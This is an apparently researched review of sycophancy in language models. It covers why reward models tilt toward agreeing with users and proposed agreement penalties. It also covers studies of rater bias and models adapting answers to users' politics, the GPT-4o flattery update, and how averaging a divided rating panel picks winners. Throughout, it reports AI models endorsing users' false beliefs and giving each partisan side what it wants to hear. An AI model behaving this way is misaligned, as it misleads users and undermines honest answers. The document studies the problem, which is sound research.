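Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture. It would apply to feedback buttons, since a person who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is rating an answer to their own message. The GPT-4o update that flattered users had added a signal from those buttons, which fits the conjecture, but OpenAI made several changes at once. Existing preference datasets also provide a hint of support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for agreeable answers varied with how the ratings were collected, although the datasets differed in many other ways.

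A proper test would give the same pair of answers to each prompt's author and to independent raters from both parties. If the raters who share the author's belief chose the answer that agreed with it as often as the author did, a preference for answers that match one's own beliefs would be enough to explain the difference between the two methods. If authors chose that answer more often than those raters did, something about having asked the question would also matter, such as not wanting to be corrected.

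### Tests on factual questions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to general-knowledge and mathematics questions with checkable answers. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, but admits to being unsure. In another, the model has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

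For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not solve the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user made a tentative suggestion.

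On the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward was generally higher for the correction. Some of the measured tilt may come from style. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have sounded warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

They next checked whether the tilt predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. This is partly expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to choose the answers. But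 the result shows that the average gap, measured on one model's answers, can predict which of another model's answers will score highest.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This is weaker evidence for their explanation because they did not vary the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models and one older one on questions where each model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the newer models preferred it in 24 to 58% of cases and the older one in 63%. The rate was 31% for the newer model that led a standard ranking of reward models at the time.

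These experiments started from finished reward models and did not measure the raters. They support the claim that optimisation amplifies a tilted reward, but the claim that biased raters produce a tilted reward rests on the mathematical proof. Training can also produce sycophancy in other ways. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy rose from 12% to 32% in a model trained on preference data in which the chosen answers agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did.

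The questions were also about nonpartisan facts. A rater's party gives little reason to care whether muscle turns into fat, so self-agreement would arise only when the rater happened to share the mistake. Many raters from one party might believe a false claim about crime or immigration, while many from the other might be eager to reject it. The tilt on political prompts could therefore be larger or smaller than on trivia, depending on who rated the answers, so the 30 to 40% figure should not be read as an estimate for those prompts.

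### A penalty for agreement

Since removing bias from raters is often impractical, Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with it:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ is just large enough to keep the trained model from agreeing more often than the base model. If training wouldn't increase agreement even without the penalty, λ is zero. In the example with a tilt of 0.20, λ is also 0.20, and the trained model agrees 50% of the time instead of 73%.

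To calculate the penalty λ exactly, the developer averages exp(β × score) over the agreeing answers and, separately, over the corrections. The developer then divides the first average by the second, takes the logarithm, and divides the result by β. This accounts for the rare high-scoring answers that a simple average would miss. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty keeps agreement from rising while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. A clear agreeing answer still beats a muddled one by the same margin as before, and the same is true among corrections.

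The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the base model already had. Yao and colleagues found that a claim in the prompt shifted the answers of every base model they tested, and that a professor's claim shifted them more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. A model that agreed with a false belief half the time before training can therefore still agree with it half the time afterwards. To reduce that rate, a developer would need a larger penalty than the one Shapira and colleagues derive.

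Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a single λ that keeps agreement from rising on average. This version can miss flattery when the parties differ. In the bottom row of the panel table, training raises agreement with A's false claim from 50% to 73% and lowers agreement with B's from 50% to 27%. The average is still 50%, so λ would be zero and the model would go on flattering A's supporters. A developer could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each party's claims.

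Both versions depend on a reliable way to detect agreement. Developers could ask another language model to judge each answer, or train a small classifier. But answers often take sides implicitly, such as by mentioning only the evidence that suits the user, and it can be hard to tell neutrality from mild endorsement. During training, the model also tends to learn behavior that the detector misses. If the detector flags "you're right" but not "many people share your concern", the model may learn to flatter in the second way.

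The evidence that such penalties work is encouraging but narrow. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the original reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while choosing with the corrected reward made it follow that opinion less closely. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

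Fein and colleagues had less success with a related method, which tried to remove the part of a reward model's internal activity that represented agreement with the user. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A developer needs to know when the user is mistaken, as well as when a response agrees with them.

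Another approach is to build the reward from a list of named behaviours, each with its own weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward of this kind, fitted to an AI model's preferences instead of people's. The AI was following written principles that discourage sycophancy, but sycophancy still got a positive weight. Because that weight was visible, the researchers could change it, and penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

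Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, and it would cover only part of the problem in politics. It applies when the user believes something false, such as that crime doubled. If the user thinks the city should spend less on police, there is no false belief to correct, and the penalty is zero however one-sided the answer is. The corrected reward would therefore not discourage a model from giving each party's supporters only the arguments they already favour.

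## How much political flattery can be traced to human ratings?

Human ratings probably cause some political flattery, but nobody has measured how much. Some researchers have searched preference data for signs that raters favour agreement, but they did not single out politics. Others have tested whether finished models adapt their answers to a user's politics, without controlling how those models were trained.

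### The early case against raters

Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested whether models echo a user's stated politics. In their test, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses, a user describes their background and beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two positions. Larger models chose the user's side more often. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political mimicry in language models, notes that Perez and colleagues also found evidence that RLHF can make this tendency worse. They suspected that flaws in human preferences were the cause.

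Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested that suspicion on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right for about 71% of new pairs, roughly as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

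Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters would choose an answer that matched the user's views and was otherwise equal at most about 56% of the time.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the endorsements, since the corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than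 the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsements scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the corrections with explanations, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot.

Using this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users said they liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues concluded that raters were likely one cause among several.

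### When agreement is not a fault

Counting every preference for agreement as bias overstates how biased raters are. If a user correctly says that violent crime fell last year, a rater is right to pick the answer that agrees.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built a grader to separate this from flattery. A language model lists the claims in the user's message and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates how the answer treats each claim on a seven-point agreeability scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The grader flags an answer for inappropriate agreement if it doesn't challenge a claim that needed correcting, and separately flags answers that strongly challenge a valid claim. The grader's verdict matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

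The researchers ran the grader on 41,783 examples from three datasets and compared the answers raters chose with the ones they rejected. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
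| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website, judging answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, choosing among four answers | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap varied a good deal with the kind of claim the user had made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
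| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid factual claims, as they should. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morals or other people, where Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer and Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

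Agreeability is a broad measure because an answer can be friendlier to a false claim and still correct it. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps fell to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim, so their preference for agreeable answers partly reflects a reasonable dislike of bad corrections.

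### Who rates, and what they are asked

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagine having written the request. On invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points among the voters and 3.4 among the crowdworkers. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more than independent raters do. Community Alignment's designers wanted to study differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its raters may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind than someone simply picking a favourite.

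The datasets also contain different conversations, which could explain some of the contrast. More of Chatbot Arena's users signalled that they did not want to be contradicted, and raters favoured agreement more strongly in such conversations. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so an agreeable answer may win because its model is better in other ways.

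Community Alignment's average gap is small, but some of the gaps within it are larger. Among its American raters, the gap on invalid factual claims was 10.1 points in favour of agreement. That figure comes from only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices, so chance could account for much of it. On contested factual claims, the gap among the same raters was 4.4 points against agreement.

The choice of grader also adds uncertainty. When two other language models regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, their choice of the more agreeable answer matched the original grader's only 54% and 61% of the time. The average gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders.

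Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not analyse political prompts separately or compare raters by party. They put false claims about immigrants in the same category as false claims about vitamins. The contested moral claims are probably the closest to a question such as whether to move part of the police budget, and all three groups of raters favoured agreement on those to some degree.

### Agreement from AI judges and user profiles

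Models can also learn from AI judges to agree with users, without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics, the written criteria that such judges apply, reward flattery. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write the rubrics. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

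The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that emphasised either each value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of wrongly agreeing with users averaged 39.9% for copies trained to show these values and 36.9% for the others. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers chose values likely to cause trouble, so the average doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics do so. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

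Telling a finished model about the user had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models a message containing a false, harmful or distorted claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person who supposedly wrote it. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the claim. The researchers used synthetic profiles and messages, and designed each message to exploit something about the person, such as a political identity that would make a correction feel like a partisan attack. Real profiles would probably have a smaller effect.

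A direct comparison of these numbers does not establish that profiles matter more than raters, because the 7-point rise measures how a finished model responds to information about a user. A profile can indicate what the user would like to hear, but the model must have learned somewhere to act on that information, possibly from human ratings.

### Models that adapt to a user's politics

Several studies have tested political flattery directly. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They changed only how the person asking introduced themselves, and checked whether the model's answers were closer to the real survey answers of Democrats or Republicans.

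| How the asker introduced themselves | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models' answers moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive on the main measure. The answers had less room to move left, but the models may also have answered from the start as if the person asking was on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative.

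The introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" leaves some doubt about the result, because a model could take it as a request to speak as a conservative. In other versions, the askers said they were researchers at a liberal or conservative think tank. These versions are harder to misread, and they produced a weaker form of the same pattern.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separately tested the effects of a user's political identity and their opinion on an issue. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included a first-person opinion but no identity, and some had both. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

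Users' political identities and stated opinions both shifted the comments, but they affected different models. Kimi-K2.5's comments were 15.8 points further right for right-wing identities than for left-wing ones, while Llama-3.3-70B's differed by only 4.6 points. For stated opinions, Llama's comments differed by 10.3 points in the user's direction and Kimi's by 5.2 points in the opposite direction. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two effects was −0.76, so the models that identity swayed most tended to be swayed least by opinions. Giving a model both kinds of information shifted its comments about as much as the stronger one alone.

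The negative correlation between deferring to people's opinions and deferring to their identities suggests that political flattery has more than one cause. If raters had simply taught models to agree with people, the two tendencies would probably be positively correlated. However, the models came from different companies, and the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.63 on 100 comments).

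Fu and colleagues also found that flattery based on identity may be harder for users to notice. When the model had no information about the user, 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the model had just the user's identity.

Users often reveal their politics without stating them. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with five political outlooks and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. They found that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. Some of this agreement was warranted, since several of the simulated users correctly believed that American elections are generally secure.

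The factual questions the researchers asked after each conversation give clearer evidence of flattery, because the right answer was the same for everyone. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to about 60 to 70% of the most right-wing users, compared with over 85% of centrists and liberals. Its answers hardly varied between these groups on the main cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most real people do.

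*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had real people rate how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics reflected their own views. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, whether models mirrored a user's perspective depended on whether they could infer it.

All these studies tested finished models, so they show that models adapt to a user's politics but not where they learned to do so. Ordinary text could teach this, because people often discuss politics with others who agree with them. Instruction training, which uses example answers instead of ratings, could also contribute. *Framing the Narrative* cites work by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who found that such training made models more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political questions from liberal or conservative users. Even the base models that Yao and colleagues tested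 shifted their answers when a prompt contained somebody's claim. To attribute political flattery to ratings, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on different ratings and give each copy the same political test.

### A left-leaning reward without partisan raters

It is equally hard to infer raters' politics from a model's political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied where in training a left-wing lean comes from. They used a language model to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and scored them with three public reward models trained on human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

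Left-leaning raters may not be the only reason reward models favor left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained 12 new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts, such as science questions and simple facts about the world. They removed the small amount of political content they found. Eleven of the 12 models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores, even though they weren't trained on anyone's political preferences.

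Fulay and colleagues checked whether style could explain the models' political lean. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, for example, a reward model might learn to mark down both. The researchers found signs of such an effect in only one of the four collections and left the rest of the lean unexplained. The models may have learned links between factual and political language from their original training text. The lean also depended on the topic, as both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate and labour unions and the right on taxes.

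A reward model's left lean is therefore not proof that its raters were partisan. The experiment doesn't rule out partisan raters either, since a reward model trained on human preferences could inherit one lean from its base model and another from its raters. The largest of the new reward models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies use today.

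### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to flattery in a commercial product. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI added that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, which is consistent with the profile effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured. Some expert testers had said before release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process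 and went ahead. The feedback came from ordinary users, not paid raters, and neither statement mentions politics.

### The size of the raters' share

The counts from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a rough idea of how strongly raters push a model towards flattery. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen answer showed inappropriate agreement in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. That is a difference of about 2 points across all pairs, including the 80% in which both answers or neither had the fault. When exactly one answer wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose it 55% of the time. The same calculation gives 58% for HH-RLHF and 50% for Community Alignment.

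A 55% win rate is a small bias, but training considerably enlarged a bias of about that size in the invented panel with parties A and B. The comparison is rough because it assumes the grader's labels are correct and ignores other differences between the answers. It suggests that ratings like those in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena could contribute substantially to flattery in some models, while ratings like Community Alignment's would add almost nothing on average.

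Finished models differ much more than these sets of ratings do. Before Bhattacharjee and colleagues added any profile, Claude 4.6 Opus wrongly agreed with about 0.2% of their test messages and Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 48%. The companies do not publish enough about their training to explain the difference, but if both used human ratings, as is common, other training decisions must have mattered a great deal.

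No comparable estimate exists for politics. Partisans clearly favour answers on their own side, and models clearly adapt to users' politics, but no experiment has shown how much of that adaptation comes from raters' partisan preferences. A rise in flattery during preference training would not show how much raters contributed, because Blank and colleagues saw such a rise even with preference data that did not favour agreement. The evidence supports treating raters as one contributor of unknown size, so a developer who completely corrected raters' partisan bias should still expect some political flattery.

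## What does ordinary averaging do with a divided panel?

Ordinary averaging usually gives the highest reward to the larger side's favourite answer, even when another answer would be acceptable to everyone. Developers average in two main ways. In pooling, they fit one reward to all raters' choices without recording who made them. In majority voting, several raters judge the same pair of answers, and the developer keeps only the verdict most of them gave.

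### A panel split 60 to 40

Suppose a model has three answers to the police-budget question: a left-wing one that supports moving the money, a right-wing one that opposes it, and a balanced one. Sixty percent of the raters rank them left, balanced, right, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The balanced answer is nobody's last choice. Every pairwise vote splits 60 to 40, with left beating balanced, balanced beating right, and left beating right.

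A pooled Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all three votes, because matching the first two would make it predict that left beats right 69% of the time, not 60%. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which predict votes of 57%, 57% and 63%.

The table shows how the result changes with the panel. The last column is for three answers that start out equally likely and a training strength of 5, as in the earlier example of parties A and B.

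| Raters on the left and right | Scores (left, balanced, right) | Share of each answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.27, 0, −0.27 | 76%, 19%, 5% |
| 55% and 45% | 0.13, 0, −0.13 | 56%, 29%, 15% |
| 50% and 50% | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 40% and 60% | −0.27, 0, 0.27 | 5%, 19%, 76% |

If the panel's majority switches political sides, a different answer wins, even though the answers themselves haven't changed. On an evenly split panel, every answer gets the same average reward, so training has no effect. That is the best case for the balanced answer, which only keeps the share of the model's outputs it started with.

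Majority voting increases the tilt. The majority prefers the left response to both the balanced and right ones, and the balanced response to the right one, so each of the three pairs gets a single label that omits the minority's votes. A 60 to 40 split then produces the same label as a 95 to 5 split. No finite gap in scores fits unanimous labels perfectly, so the reward model keeps widening the gap until a penalty on large scores stops it or training ends.

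### Points for each rival beaten

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. For every 100 raters in the example, the left answer gets 120 points (two from each of 60 people), the balanced answer 100 and the right answer 80. The reward model's scores put the answers in the same order because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The proof assumes plentiful data, that each pair of answers is compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

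A Borda winner can depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the language model also writes a second balanced answer, which every rater ranks just below the first. The original balanced answer now gets 200 points and the left answer 180, so the balanced answer wins, even though no rater has changed their ranking of the first three answers. If a balanced answer gets the highest pooled reward, a developer therefore can't assume that the raters preferred it to their own side's answer.

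Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the original example, the 40% on the right could pretend that the balanced answer was their favourite. It would then get 140 points and beat the left answer's 120, a better outcome for them than honest voting would produce. The majority could respond by pretending to like the balanced answer least. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, with k raters, any method that gives them no reason to lie can do k times worse than the best possible result.

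### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". A rater's politics is one example. When the input leaves it out, a partisan split looks like chance differences among similar raters.

Comparisons also lose much of the information about how strongly people feel. Suppose every rater values their favourite answer at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If they all value the balanced answer at 0.9, its average value is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the left answer and 0.4 for the right one. If they all value it at 0.1, its average is the lowest of the three. Each rater ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so raters who always choose the answer they value more would produce identical preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the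 ranking by average value from comparisons like these.

One example of the danger is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which seriously harms the students who need the money for the sake of a small convenience to the majority.

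Pooling ranks answers by average value when the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Partisan differences don't act this way, because people disagree much more about one-sided answers than about balanced ones.

Ratings on a scale keep some of the information that comparisons lose. With the approval scores from Stray and colleagues, a panel that was 60% liberal would give the liberal answer an average of about 0.64, the balanced one 0.69 and the conservative one 0.58. The balanced answer would win, and would keep winning until liberals made up about 78% of the panel. If the same people only compared answers, and each chose the one their side rated higher on average, the liberal answer would win whenever liberals were a majority.

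### How much welfare pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how far the average value that users place on a trained model's answers can fall below the best achievable average. They measured this by distortion, which is the best achievable average divided by the average that training achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of the value that was possible.

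The result depends on how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. Gölz and colleagues put values on a scale from 0 to 1. They multiply the difference between two answers' values by a number, here called sharpness, to get the log-odds that a rater picks the more valued answer. At a sharpness of 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, but an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

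The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose 20% of raters value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. At a sharpness of 5, the minority almost always picks its favorite and the majority picks against it only 62% of the time, so that answer wins about half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. The minority's favorite is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others. If each rater supplies one anonymous comparison, no method can do better than guessing in this case.

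For large values of sharpness, the unavoidable distortion is about half the sharpness, and the distortion of a pooled Bradley–Terry reward is at least about twice that. The pooled reward's distortion can grow exponentially with sharpness when the language model has to stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require. This can happen if raters mostly compare two answers with a popular third one that the model rarely writes. The scores of the first two then reflect how each does against the third, and can put them in the wrong order. Because the model has to stay close to its starting point, it can't switch to the third answer, and training may lead it to favor the worse of the other two.

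Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, without using scores. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it doesn't help the balanced answer in the 60–40 example. The left answer wins both of its head-to-head votes, so Nash learning would also choose it.

The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended it to every group named in advance by recording each user's groups and letting the model's answers depend on them. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving different coffees to different people is harmless, but on the police budget the same method would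 maximise approval by giving left-wing and right-wing users the answers each side wants to hear.

### Contested pairs that look settled

In principle, a pooled reward model should at least score the two answers in a contested pair closer together than those in an agreed pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers describe majority voting as the standard way to handle such disagreement.

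Reward models trained on each dataset were tested on new pairs by measuring the gap between the two answers' scores. For a model trained on majority labels to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale, the average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 0.86 where most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's label made the gaps smaller overall, but they were still similar for contested and agreed pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, also favored one answer even in ties. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of winning in agreed pairs and 76% in ties.

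Most of the disagreements concerned length, complexity or unclear requests, not politics. The result shows that reward models can be confident about an answer that divides people, but not how they treat a partisan split.

A later test, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), compared reward models' scores with people's average ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The scores matched the ratings substantially less well where the raters disagreed. The models also gave different scores to answers that people rated about equally.

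Some developers train on the vote shares, so a 60–40 split counts as 0.6 instead of 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. An answer that half the raters love and half hate can therefore get the same score as one that leaves everyone lukewarm. They instead predict a mean and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the means and spreads leaves every predicted vote unchanged. They therefore add rough labels rating each answer as poor, middling or good.

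A mean and a spread still describe a single hump, but a partisan panel's ratings may form two. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a reward model that can represent several clusters of opinion, and its predictions became more clustered as human raters disagreed more. To train a language model, a developer still has to turn those clusters into one number, and taking the mean brings back the averaging problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. In a test on harmful requests, this cut the share of cases in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher from 25% to 13%. They did not test it on political disagreement, where it would probably favour balanced answers but also bland ones that annoy no one.

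### Correcting a rater's scale

People use rating scales differently. One rater's scores may run from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100, even if they agree about every answer. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this with two numbers per rater, an offset for how generous the rater is and a slope for how far apart their scores are.

predicted rating = slope × shared reward + offset

A rater who has scored only six answers gives little evidence about their slope or offset, so the method pulls both estimates towards the average for all raters, and pulls harder when an estimate is less certain. Raj tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored AI answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a new score fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

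If the slope is positive, this correction leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, because a higher reward always means a higher predicted rating. The method therefore predicts the same favourite for everyone. Raj proved this and confirmed it in the data, where the share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% both with and without individual corrections.

In the 60–40 example, a generous right-wing rater and a strict one would get different offsets, but the formula would still predict that both liked the left answer best. A negative slope would reverse that, but it would also predict that the rater preferred muddled answers to clear ones. Representing a rater's side requires another term that depends on both the rater's politics and the answer's, which matrix factorisation adds. Raj also found no reliable effect of political orientation on the fitted slopes and offsets, so people's politics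 may affect which answers they like without affecting how they use the scale.

### Errors that raters share

The usual argument for averaging is that individual mistakes cancel out. If some raters misread the left answer and others misread the right one, the error in the average shrinks as the panel grows. Averaging does not remove errors that point the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions might cause such errors. For example, the strain of long shifts spent reading distressing material might lead raters to favour emotionally validating answers. They propose a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect in preference data.

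The same arithmetic applies to partisanship. Suppose it affects 20% of judgements, and in those it makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall vote shifts by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the score gap shifts by about 0.12. Collecting ten times as many judgements under the same conditions would only measure the shifted vote more precisely.

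Raters who resemble each other also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The panel then gives about as much information as 48 independent raters. If the population were evenly divided, 48 independent raters would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about one time in six, while 1,000 would almost never do so. A developer who hires raters through a few contractors or from a few regions could therefore get a clear partisan majority by accident.

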